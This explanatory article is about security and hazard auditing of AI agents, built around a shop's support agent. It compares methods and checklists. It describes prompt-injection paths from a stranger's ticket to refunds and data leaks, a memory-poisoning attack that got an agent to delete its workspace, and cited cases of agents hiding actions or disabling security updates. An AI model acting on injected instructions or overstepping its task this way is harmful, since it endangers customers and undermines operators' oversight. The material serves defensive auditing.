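1. The stranger leads to the ticket reader.
2. The ticket reader leads to the agent.
3. The agent leads to the email sender and the report runner.
4. Those lead to any mailbox, to billing and to storage.
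5. Storage leads to the refund job.
6. The refund job leads to customers' cards.

So a stranger with no account at the shop may be able to cause a payment. The stranger would have to use the ticket to persuade the agent to save a report that looks like a refund list, which may be difficult, but the agent's permissions would not prevent it. A review of the agent's access would probably miss this because the agent has no permission to issue refunds. It has permission to save a file, and the refund job's settings allow that file to trigger a payment.

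Auditors find the leak when they start the search from the data. Data can pass from the customer database to the agent, from the agent to the email sender, and from there to any mailbox. That path alone is enough for an accidental disclosure. Since the stranger can also reach the agent, they could cause the disclosure on purpose.

The shop can block each path with one change. For the leak, it can make the email tool send only to the address on the record the agent opened for this ticket, and send nothing if the agent has opened a second record. A looser rule, such as allowing any address in the customer database, would stop strangers but not a registered customer who asks for somebody else's details. The stricter rule works only if the agent carries nothing over from the previous ticket.

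To block the path to refunds, the shop can give the report runner a new account that can write only to a reports folder the refund job doesn't watch. This also removes the unwanted access to billing. Disconnecting the ticket reader would block both of the stranger's paths, but then the agent couldn't answer tickets.

The auditors should search the map again after each change. With the email path closed, customer data can still go from the agent to the report runner and into the reports folder. If an outside accountant can open that folder, the shop has a second leak. A path on the map shows only that the settings appear to permit that flow of data, so someone still has to test it with harmless data.

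OpenAI uses three terms to describe what an agent can reach and the harm it could do. An agent's *reachable surface* is the data and systems it can access, together with the actions and destinations open to it, which is roughly what the search finds. Its *effective blast radius* is the harm that remains possible when the controls work. Its *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential result it can produce before another person or system must make an independent decision. Before the changes, that included paying refunds with no employee involved. If the refund job instead held every payment above 50 euros for approval, no single unapproved payment could exceed 50 euros, but a hundred payments of 49 euros would still go through.

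### What a tool declares about itself

Auditors would have much less of this work to do if every tool came with a declaration of what it could do. Servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) already supply a description of each tool and the inputs it accepts. But *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the protocol offers only minimal, optional annotations beyond this and advises treating tools as untrusted. The report runner's declaration could truthfully describe a tool that saves weekly reports, yet leave out the account the tool uses and that account's rights in billing. Whoever wrote the declaration may never have heard of the refund job. Auditors can use declarations as a first list of tools, but they still have to check the accounts.

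Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every tool to carry labels that show whether it can read, write or execute, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. Separate software would check each call before it runs. It could block private data from going to a tool that writes to the outside world, and ask the user when a label is "unsure".

They tested the idea on a formal model of a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A program searched every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length for one in which private data reached the wrong tool. It quickly found some when the agent was unrestricted, but none once the restrictions were in place. The restricted agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell the participants. This is the same kind of search as the one through the shop's map, except that a computer does it exhaustively and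 accounts for the order of events.

The guarantee holds only for the model, though, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would enforce it in a working agent. It also depends on accurate labels. The researchers suggest that a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but that for tools from an open market it would need to require some form of certification or use only trusted suppliers.

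### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Auditors can find one common kind of dangerous path more quickly by checking whether an agent combines three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, warns against this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The support agent has all three through its database, its tickets and its email tool.

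Auditors can easily overlook the ways an agent can send data out. Stolen data can leave in the address of an image or web page that a tool requests, or in a link that the agent shows to a user, so an agent with no email tool may still fail the test. A single connection can also meet all three conditions. Willison cites GitHub's MCP server, through which an agent could read public issues that anyone can file, open private code repositories and publish what it found in a pull request (a proposed change to the code).

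Willison advises avoiding the combination altogether because nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection reliably. He is suspicious of filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks. If an attacker makes 20 attempts and each has an independent 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Within a single session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

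- (A) it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- (B) it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- (C) it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously and needs human approval or some other reliable check. The shop can't give up A, because it has no control over who writes tickets. Without B, the agent could answer general questions about delivery times but couldn't find anyone's parcel. That leaves C, so the shop would have to approve messages or restrict where they can go. Meta accepts limiting an email assistant to trusted recipients as one way to remove C, but a customer the shop trusts with her own address still shouldn't receive anyone else's.

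Property C includes changes of state, so it covers more than Willison's outbound channel. It applies to the refund path, where the harm is a payment and no data has to leave. But Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, when an agent with no access to private data can still do harm. The shop's agent would fit that description if it lost the customer database but kept the report runner. It could still read a stranger's ticket and save a file that triggers refunds. The rule would apply if the auditor classed storage as a sensitive system, but an auditor who hadn't traced the refund job would have no reason to do that, so the quick test can't replace the map.

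Long-term memory causes a further problem. Meta counts the properties within a session and treats a fresh context window (the text a model has in front of it) as the start of a new session. If an agent stores a stranger's instruction in memory on Monday and reads it back in a new session on Tuesday, the instruction is still untrustworthy. Auditors would have to treat the memory as an untrusted source or control what can enter it.

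Neither test covers accidents, such as a scheduling agent that reveals a diagnosis when it explains why someone is busy. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. It also says some useful agents will be hard to fit within the rule, such as a background process that can't stop to wait for a person.

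Tests like these can also produce many false alarms. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined skills from ClawHub, a public registry, in *When Safe Skills Collide*. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that extends what an agent can do. They looked for eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and defined ten forbidden combinations. Of 1,520 skills, 651 contained no forbidden combination on their own. Those 651 skills form 211,575 possible pairs, and 22.25% of the pairs contained a forbidden combination when the two skills' capabilities were pooled.

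Most of those warnings were wrong. The scanner matched patterns in code and descriptions, so it could flag a skill for a capability the skill didn't have. Wang and colleagues had two language models assess 200 of the warnings, and a person then reviewed every one. After weighting the results by how common each combination was, they estimated that 18.2% of warnings were real (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). On that estimate, at most about 6.8% of all pairs were dangerous, which is still thousands of pairs that checking each skill alone would miss. Scanning for combinations seems worth doing if someone has time to review the results.

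### Recording what the agent did as a graph

The shop's map shows the paths an agent could take, but after an incident auditors also need to know which one it took. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph called Agent-BOM, for "agent bill of materials", that combines the agent's components with a record of its work. The name comes from the software bill of materials, a list of the parts in a program.

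The graph has two layers. The static layer contains lasting components, such as the model, its instructions, the tools and the long-term memory. The runtime layer contains the steps of a task, including the input, the goal the agent formed, its reasoning, decision and action, and the result. Arrows connect the steps to each other, to the components they used and to other agents. Labels record details such as where text came from, whether the source was trustworthy and whether a user confirmed the action.

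An audit rule has four parts: a starting point, a backward search for the cause, a forward search for the effects, and the conditions that count as a violation. A rule for tool misuse, for example, starts at a tool call. The backward search looks for the content that led to the call, and the forward search looks for what the call changed. The call counts as a violation if it contained a dangerous instruction, untrusted content influenced it, and its effects went beyond the original task.

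Li and colleagues built this as an add-on to OpenClaw, a program for running agents, with GPT-5 as the model. They reproduced four attacks based on published cases. In one, an attacker disguised a deletion command as a maintenance rule, and the agent saved it to memory. In a later session, the agent retrieved the rule and deleted its own workspace. An ordinary log of that session would show the deletion but not its cause. The graph linked the deletion to the memory entry, and the entry to the attacker's message. The other three attacks involved a weather skill that secretly sent out local files, an altered message between cooperating agents, and a malicious agent that got another to send an email without the user's confirmation. The add-on reconstructed the chain of events in all four.

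This demonstration used attacks whose course the researchers already knew. Li and colleagues don't report how many unfamiliar attacks the rules would find, how often they would flag ordinary work, or whether an auditor with the graph does better than one with ordinary logs. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the recording software. They warn that if it fails to capture memory writes or messages between agents, the graph will be incomplete and the audit may miss risks.

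Agent-BOM would do little to help an auditor find the refund path before somebody used it. In the static layer, arrows connect the agent to its instructions, model, tools, skills and code, but no arrow runs from a tool to the account behind it or from storage to a refund job. The runtime layer can record the agent saving a file and the effects of that, but only after it happens. An auditor looking for unused paths still has to read the permission settings and ask the finance team what happens to new files.

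Maps of permissions also leave out how the model behaves. Wang and colleagues directly asked models to download and run a program, using pairs of skills that made this possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted the download in all 39 trials and ran the program in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after downloading, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the researchers varied the skills but kept the request the same, the models complied most often with no extra skills installed, in 17 of 18 trials. The skills determined what an agent could reach, but whether it acted depended largely on the model. The risk on every path may therefore change if the shop's supplier replaces the model, even though the map stays the same.

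## Which methods find hazards that a list of permissions does not show?

Suppose the shop has closed both paths on its map, and the support agent can now do only what the shop intended. The shop then adds a tool that erases a customer's record when the customer asks. The permission is correct because the agent needs it to handle these requests. But the agent could erase Maria Keller's record before her refund goes out, leaving the refund job with no card to pay. It could erase the record of a different Maria Keller. Or it could act in May on a request queued since March, after she had changed her mind and placed a new order.

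In each case the agent takes a permitted action in the wrong order, on the wrong data or at the wrong time. A permission specifies who may delete customer records, but usually not what has to happen before the deletion.

As with leaks between agents, the final output may not reveal the problem, since the customer gets the same confirmation whether or not something went wrong. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a digital workspace, examined unsafe runs from 20 agent configurations. Some agents completed the task and delivered a result with no sign of a problem. In about 80% of those runs, the evidence was in a tool call, an exchange with an outside system or a lasting change to stored data. The figure covers only runs already classed as unsafe, so it doesn't show how common unsafe runs are.

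Safety engineers have several methods for finding such hazards in advance. They differ mainly in whether the team starts from open questions, the system's parts, what an operation should do, or what people could lose.

### What-if reviews and failure mode analysis

A structured what-if review needs a map of the environment, a list of topics to cover and a few people who know the work. For the support agent, this group might be the head of customer service, the developer who built the tools and someone from finance. They follow a ticket from its arrival to the reply and ask what-if questions at each step. What if the same ticket arrives twice? What if the customer has died and her son is writing? What if the database is down when the agent looks up the order? For each question, the team records the likely consequence, the existing safeguards and any further action.

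The review takes an afternoon and needs little training. It brings together people who rarely talk, so someone from finance can mention a refund job that the developers have never heard of. But it depends on the questions people think to ask. The list of topics helps, but the team can't tell whether it has missed something important.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of parts, which the team can take from the agent's inventory entry. The team asks how each part could fail, what would cause the failure, what effect it would have and how anyone would notice. For example, the supplier of the report runner might rename the field that marks an order as returned. The weekly report would then show no returns, and the staff might think it had been a good week. The shop could prevent this by making the tool stop when it can't find the field.

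*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI. The tool failures it covers include timeouts, inconsistent results and changes to a tool's interface. It also covers organisational weaknesses, such as unclear rules about who handles a problem, because these affect whether anyone detects and contains a technical failure. Teams can take a starting list of failures from *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), which draws on published research and evidence from GitHub. It sorts failures by type, stage of work and agent capability involved.

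FMEA would probably have missed the path from a stranger's ticket to a refund, because no part on that path fails. The ticket reader delivers the ticket, the report runner saves a file and the refund job pays what the file lists. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied an AI company's use of coding agents and decided against FMEA for this reason. They wanted methods that could find hazards in how working parts interact.

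### A hazard and operability study of one deletion

Engineers at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. In an early version, three people met three days a week for four months to examine the design of a phenol plant. A HAZOP team divides a plant into sections and states what each should do. For each section, it then uses a fixed list of guide words to find ways the section could depart from that intention. For flow in a pipe, for example, "no" means no flow and "reverse" means flow in the wrong direction. The team looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation and decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

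For an agent, a section can be a single tool call. The shop might state the purpose of its deletion call as follows: when a verified customer asks for erasure, delete her record once, after all her orders and refunds have closed. Seven guide words then give the following results.

| Guide word | What could happen | Possible cause | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The agent confirms a deletion that never took place | The tool timed out, and the agent assumed it had worked | Look for the record again before confirming |
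| More | The tool deletes every customer | The agent left the customer number blank, and the tool treated that as "all" | Refuse any call without exactly one customer number |
| Less | The record disappears, but copies of the address remain | Nobody listed the reports that contain it | Keep a list of copies and delete them too |
| Reverse | An erased record comes back | Staff restored an older backup | Repeat recent deletions after every restoration |
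| Other than | The tool deletes someone else's record | Two customers have the same name | Take the customer number from the verified login |
| Early | The customer doesn't get her refund | The agent deleted the record before the refund job ran | Refuse while an order or refund is open |
| Late | The customer loses a new order | Her old request waited in a queue | Ask her again if the request is more than a week old |

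None of these deviations requires an extra permission. Several of the safeguards are checks inside the tool, so they would work even if the agent misunderstood the ticket.

HAZOP works well here because the deletion call has a clear purpose. If a company tells a general assistant to "help with my email", the team has much less to compare the agent's behaviour against. Carlucci and colleagues decided against HAZOP partly because it assumes well-defined steps with a clear intention and doesn't assume an adversary. HAZOP also takes time. Studying a medium-sized chemical plant, with about 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping, takes around 40 meetings. The shop could study its deletion call in an hour or two, but it would have to choose which other calls to study as closely.

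Other guide words may suit AI better. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if". A decision-maker has 90 minutes to use these words, without automated help, to find objections that a safety analysis has not recorded. Someone examining the deletion call might use "assumed" to ask whether any tool verifies the customer's identity, or whether each relies on another to do it. In a separate exercise, the decision-maker looks for two or three errors planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are. The shop could test its auditors in the same way.

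### STPA and the calendar agent

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from what people could lose. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works. The Australian Signals Directorate is among the agencies that recommend it for agents. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, describe four steps:

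1. Define the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, the instructions they give (called control actions) and the information that comes back.
3. Find the ways each control action could be unsafe. It might be missing, harmful in itself, badly timed or out of order, or it might stop too soon or go on too long.
4. Work out the scenarios that could cause each unsafe action or otherwise lead to a hazard.

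Doshi and colleagues adapted these steps to the calendar agent described earlier. In their example, a user schedules treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then reveals the medical appointment in an email to colleagues about the change. It has permission to read the calendar and send the email, and nobody has attacked it.

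The analysis begins with the people affected. The user deals with the agent directly, while the other invitees to the meeting depend on it indirectly. The user values privacy, so one possible loss is the disclosure of private information. The other invitees value timely communication, so another possible loss is that they learn about a change too late.

The team then looks for behaviour that could cause these losses, such as the agent putting private details in an email or moving a meeting without telling anyone. The team decides which losses are important enough to address and turns them into requirements. Doshi and colleagues arrive at two requirements. The first is that a notification should contain only the essential details of the event, and no private reason for the change unless the user authorises it. The second is that whenever the agent changes an event, it should promptly tell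 all other attendees.

A language model could read these requirements and still break them, partly because "essential" is open to interpretation. Doshi and colleagues therefore turn them into rules for separate software to enforce. The privacy rule treats the details of an event as private from anyone not attending it. Information derived from those details must be at least as private, and no email may contain anything private from its recipient. Bob isn't attending the medical appointment, so an email to him can't mention it. The notification rule requires the agent to send each attendee one email after every call that changes an event.

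The software can enforce these rules in four ways:

- It can block a call, such as an email containing private data.
- It can require one, such as a notification after a change.
- It can allow a call without asking, such as the first notification to each attendee.
- It can ask the user to confirm an uncertain or serious action, such as including private information in an email.

The user therefore doesn't have to approve every call, and is less likely to stop reading the requests.

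Rules can conflict, however. As a cautious option, Doshi and colleagues suggest blocking emails after the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list events to find the clash and then send a required notification after moving the meeting, so a block that lasts for the rest of the task would prevent the notification. If the block applies only to the next call, the agent can list the events, move the meeting and then send an email that reveals the appointment. They also suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, which would avoid both problems.

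An auditor could apply the four kinds of unsafe control action to the notification, though Doshi and colleagues don't do this for this agent. The agent might send no email, send one that contains private information, send one before the calendar has saved the change, or stop after telling two of three people. The third case exposes a gap in the notification rule, which requires an email after every call that tries to change an event, even if the change fails. People could therefore receive news of a move that never happened.

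### What the Alloy model checked

The search of the calendar agent described earlier found leaks only when the agent had no rules. Doshi and colleagues ran it in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in formal logic. Their model contains the steps of a task, the functions of the tools and the messages between them, with labels for whether data is confidential and whether it is trustworthy. They define a leak as private data reaching a tool that isn't authorised to receive it. The model also requires safeguards, such as the user's confirmation, at particular points.

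Alloy's analyser searches only up to a chosen number of steps, so with a limit of ten it would not find a leak that took eleven steps.

The Alloy model contains no language model. The analyser tries foolish sequences as well as sensible ones, so the result doesn't depend on the agent making good choices, but it does require every piece of private data to carry the right label. That is hard to ensure in a working agent, because the results of tool calls go into the text that the language model reads and can influence everything it writes afterwards. If the agent writes "the organiser has to see a doctor", the software must recognise that this came from a private event. If the software instead treats everything the agent writes after reading the calendar as private, it will interrupt the user over harmless emails too.

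Doshi and colleagues have not yet tested the rules in a deployed system. When they do, they plan to measure how many risky interactions the software covers and how much it burdens users.

### Adding an attacker

Anyone who can send a calendar invitation can give the agent text to read. STPA-Sec, Young and Leveson's security extension of STPA, follows similar steps but considers deliberate attacks as well as accidents. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) explains that STPA-Sec concentrates on controlling a system's vulnerabilities instead of trying to avoid threats.

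For the calendar agent, the loss would still be the disclosure of private information, and the unsafe action would still be sending an email that contains it. The auditor would add ways someone could deliberately make the agent send that email. For example, an outsider could send an invitation with a hidden instruction to forward the user's schedule. Doshi and colleagues' privacy rule, which protects against accidental disclosure, would also block this email if the labels were correct, because the outsider isn't attending the user's other events.

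STPA-Priv is a related version for privacy, and STPA-SafeSec is one for analysing safety and security together. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020), which deals with vehicle software, describes a comparison between STPA-Sec and a method called CHASSIS. STPA-Sec was stronger on how people and technology work together, while CHASSIS followed the flow of information and considered what attackers and misusers might do. Auditors who use STPA-Sec on an agent would therefore still need to search its map for routes from untrusted text to private data.

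### What STPA costs and what it can miss

Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate the potential size of an analysis for a small system with five components and 20 control actions. Each action can be unsafe in four ways, and each unsafe action can lead to four kinds of scenario:

20 × 4 = 80 unsafe control actions

80 × 4 = 320 loss scenarios

At ten minutes each, these 400 items would take a team about 67 hours, not counting time for fixes. By this calculation, the work grows in proportion to the number of control actions, since each one adds at most four unsafe actions and 16 scenarios. Raeisdanaei and colleagues warn instead of exponential growth. A team can reduce the work by starting with the most serious losses, but it may then miss hazards that lead to the others.

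Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a larger environment, a company that develops AI and uses a coding agent to change its own software. One unsafe action was a late order to stop the agent. The safety team might decide correctly, but the approval process could delay the decision, or the warning could sit in a queue. An inventory could correctly list who may stop the agent and still not reveal these delays.

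They also read published safety policies to see who was responsible for each decision. The policies identified someone who could expand the agent's use, but nobody with a matching power to restrict it. Companies may have assigned that power internally without publishing it. Asking who can restrict the agent is still useful for the shop, where many people might be able to request more access for the agent while nobody has the job of taking it away.

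STPA is used mainly to find flaws in how people and software control a system, so it can miss how ordinary work weakens a good design. Carlucci and colleagues therefore also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to map how activities affect one another and examine what happens when several vary within normal limits at the same time. For example, human reviewers receive the agent's code with its explanation, so they may check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. The agent's work also gradually becomes part of the tests and examples that people use to judge its later work.

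FRAM has limits here too. Its users normally observe people at work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents. The method also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it isn't suited to an agent that deliberately evades the controls placed on it.

### Language models as analysis assistants

Much of the work in these methods is applying the same questions to a long list, so using a language model is tempting. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes using GPT-4o to help analyse an assistant that recommends hiking trails. The analysis considered 20 groups of people who might be affected and identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

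Some of the results were useful. The researchers say they would not otherwise have anticipated that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas. The model made hazards easy to generate, but people still had to supervise the merging of 1,159 hazards into 50 and decide which ones mattered. The researchers explored safeguards for only three.

They also found a problem with one of their own safeguards. They had proposed a dashboard for monitoring the assistant but had not made sure anyone would look at it regularly. They then added automatic alerts and assigned someone to check each month with the person who monitored the dashboard.

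Studies disagree about how accurately language models analyse hazards. Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o to analyse an aircraft's wheel brakes. Reviewers rated 39 of 50 unsafe control actions (78%) and 49 of 50 loss scenarios (98%) as correct and useful. The second figure is hard to trust because the instructions to the model included hazards from unrelated systems, and the reviewers rated all 22 scenarios about those hazards as correct and useful. One described a satellite failing to collect scientific data. The wheel brake example also came from a public handbook that may have been in the model's training data.

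Other studies found weaker results for language models. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reviews several earlier studies. In one, by Diemert and Weber, 64% of the model's answers contained something useful. Raeisdanaei and colleagues describe fewer than half of the outputs in their work as correct. Qi and colleagues tested four models on HAZOP and found that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. When Charalampidou and colleagues studied STPA, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) finds that language models speed up the writing of an FMEA but score severity, frequency and ease of detection inconsistently.

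These percentages measure how much of the model's output is good. They don't measure how many hazards the model missed, which matters more to an auditor. If the model finds 10 of 100 real hazards and reports nothing else, all of its output is correct, but it has missed 90 hazards.

Siddique argues that a model's list can also make people miss more hazards. Engineers may search only for the kinds of hazard on the list, and doubt a hazard they found themselves because it isn't there. He estimates, but did not measure, that people reviewing an AI draft spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking it, which leaves less time to look for omissions. He also cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The consultants weren't analysing hazards, so the effect could be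 larger or smaller in an audit.

As a simple precaution, the auditors can write their own list of hazards before they see the model's. They can then ask the model to find gaps in their list, or have it write its own list separately and combine the two. Siddique expects either approach to reduce the influence of the model's draft, but his argument is mainly theoretical.

The assistant can create hazards of its own. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, applied STPA to a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA. They found that the tool could fail to log a call to a model, email a report with unresolved errors, or follow a system description that someone had altered to steer the analysis. The last hazard is especially relevant to audits of agents, because an assistant that reads the shop's tickets or tool descriptions might find an instruction there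 to leave something out of the report.

The choice of model also affects the results. On three hardware systems, including an infusion pump, Tetteh and colleagues' tool listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system with GPT-4o and 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. A longer list isn't necessarily better, but an auditor who sees only one list can't tell how much the choice of model affected it.

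Tetteh and colleagues reduced some of these problems by having ordinary software create a blank entry for every combination of control action and failure type. The model must fill each entry or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip one unnoticed. They also gave the tool 21 principles, such as not inventing safety standards. On 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, its average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

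When the test was repeated under controlled settings, the version of the tool with no written rules identified the most hazards in its own design. An earlier run had suggested that stronger rules helped. An audit team should therefore run such a tool more than once before relying on what it finds or omits.

### Choosing a method

The effort in this table is a rough estimate for a single agent like the shop's, not a measurement.

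| Method | Effort | Skill needed | Hazards it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What-if review | An afternoon | Knowledge of the daily work | Anything nobody thinks to ask about |
| FMEA | One or two days | Technical knowledge of each part | Harm that occurs when every part works |
| HAZOP | An hour or two per tool call | An experienced leader and a clear purpose for the call | Attacks, and interactions between several calls |
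| STPA | Several days or more | Training in the method and knowledge of how the organisation makes decisions | Gradual weakening of controls |
| STPA-Sec | More than STPA alone | The same, plus security knowledge | Particular routes that information or an attacker could take |

The shop could start with a what-if review of the whole agent, then use HAZOP for calls that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as deleting a record or sending an email. STPA is more likely to be worthwhile when several people and agents direct one another and a mistake could do serious harm.

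Two teams using the same method may find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues expect analysts to draw different diagrams from the same documents, and Siddique makes a similar point about experienced engineers. If next year's audit finds more hazards, the cause may be a new team rather than a more dangerous environment. Auditors should therefore keep the diagrams and assumptions behind their findings.

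Trials on AI agents have so far not closely studied agents in everyday use. Doshi and colleagues analysed a small example, and Carlucci and colleagues analysed a typical company reconstructed from public documents. Hong and colleagues based their example on AllTrails, an existing assistant, but examined it from outside and imagined how it might expand. Tetteh and colleagues analysed their own working tool from its description. The evidence for HAZOP and FMEA is thinner. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP among industrial methods that could help make systems built on language models safer, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* sets out how FMEA could apply to them. None of this work shows how many hazards a team would find or miss in an agent that an organisation already relies on.

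## What belongs on an audit checklist, and how is each answer tested?

HAZOP and STPA identify hazards specific to one agent. A checklist contains the questions worth asking about every agent, so that a team in a hurry doesn't forget to check the backups and next year's team asks the same questions. Several organisations have published checklists, which overlap a good deal on access and approval but much less on recovery, and few include criteria for what counts as proof.

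### What the published lists cover

The broadest source is the guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies sort the risks into five groups:

- Privilege risks come from excessive access and stolen identities. The agencies' example is a procurement agent whose broad access nobody re-examined after launch.
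- Design and configuration risks include a permission check that runs only when the system starts.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, such as switching off security updates to keep a server running.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and suppliers, as in the cascade of replanning described earlier.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which agent or decision caused a result.

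Their advice for operating agents is more concrete. Organisations should log an agent's internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs, and compare the agent's reports with other systems' records. The people who design or run the system, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

The guidance contains more than a hundred recommendations of this kind, but it doesn't rank them or describe the evidence that would show an organisation follows them. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, that rules out the shop's support agent, which handles customers' addresses, so an auditor could reasonably start by asking whether the job needs an agent.

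*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists hazards instead of safeguards. Several are familiar from the shop example: goal hijack (which includes prompt injection), tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, and cascading failures. Others are compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory and insecure messages between agents. The last two are persuasive explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions, and "rogue" agents that conceal what they do or act on their own. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say early users have already experienced all ten, though they name an incident for only six. OWASP reports that more than 100 experts contributed, and their agreement is a good reason to ask about each entry. But the list leaves out ordinary accidents, such as deleting the wrong Maria Keller's record, and no entry concerns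 backups.

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* is much shorter, with seven yes-or-no questions about the agent's identity and access, its records, human oversight, the model's built-in protections, limits inside the tools, screening of inputs and outputs, and testing against prompt injection. It links them to two risks, rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data. No question covers outside suppliers, other agents, backups or how to stop the agent. Someone who answers "no" gets a short explanation of why the safeguard matters, except on testing, where the advice repeats the question. Google presents the assessment as a way to start conversations, and it would suit a first meeting between the shop's owner and its developers.

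OpenAI's guide comes closest to an auditor's list because it pairs each of eight kinds of failure with something to validate. For identity abuse, for example, a security team should confirm that cancelling access works as intended. For runaway execution, it should confirm that enforceable limits exist. The guide also calls for response drills, including one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data, before an agent gets broad autonomy.

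NIST's contribution was still incomplete in late 2026. It had announced plans for "overlays", which select and adapt controls from its general security catalogue for one kind of system, including overlays for single agents and for several agents working together. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026), records a January discussion draft on predictive AI and an October name change, which followed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". An auditor may therefore need to search for the overlays under both the old and new names. A separate NIST document, AI 300-1, leaves entire systems to future work, according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026). More than 80 organisations and individuals had sent NIST substantive comments on securing agents. Their main message,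 according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), was to extend existing frameworks instead of building a new one.

### Stated, configured and tested answers

Suppose the auditors ask whether the support agent can delete orders. The head of customer service says no, which is a stated answer and shows what she believes. The database administrator finds the agent's account listed as read-only on the settings page, which is a configured answer. Somebody then tries to delete a test order with the agent's own database tool, and the database rejects the deletion, which is a tested answer.

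A stated answer can be wrong because the person giving it has outdated information, as the agent's owner did about the report runner. Configured answers go wrong in less obvious ways. In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the researchers set Claude's permission for creating an email draft to "Needs approval", but the request in the browser's log indicated that no approval was necessary. A later check might still have stopped the draft, but an auditor who looked only at the menu would have missed the discrepancy.

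An auditor also needs to know how the software interprets each setting. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) examined 2,660 coding-agent configurations. Of these, 409 (15.4%) either fetched an outside tool package without locking its version or gave the agent broad permission in advance to run commands. A scan like this is an easy way to find settings that need attention. But the researchers had to revise their counts after correcting how they treated one documented exception to a permission rule. Some counts changed even where their scanner and a second mechanical check had agreed, because both checks contained the same error.

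A test result applies only to one version of the system, on one day, and to the route somebody tried. If the auditors test on a copy, the result also depends on how closely the copy resembles the real system. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), which gives a "how" for the questions on its readiness checklist, recommends running complete, realistic workflows in an environment that mirrors the live one. Auditors also need to know that the test could have exposed a problem. An unauthorized deletion would also fail if the database were down, so they should first delete a test order with an account that has permission to do so.

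Some answers can't be verified, because a supplier may not let the shop see an agent's full configuration, for example. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes a prototype auditing assistant that marks such a point "not externally verifiable" and lists the evidence someone would have to supply. This is better than recording the supplier's assurance as a pass.

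### A model checklist

The sixteen questions below combine the published lists with the hazards found at the shop. Nobody has tested whether this particular set reduces harm.

| Area | Question | Evidence to demand | A failed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Does every running agent have its own identity and a current owner? | The registry, compared with login records, the store of keys and the gateway's settings | Two agents share an account, or the owner left in June |
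| Identity | Do the agent's keys expire? | Issue and expiry dates from the system that holds the keys | A two-year-old key sits in a script |
| Permissions | Can the agent do anything its task doesn't need? | Effective permissions for every account, and a refused attempt on a test record | A screenshot that says "read-only" |
| Permissions | Can the agent change its own access or limits? | A refused attempt to raise a limit, made from the agent's account | The account belongs to the administrators' group |
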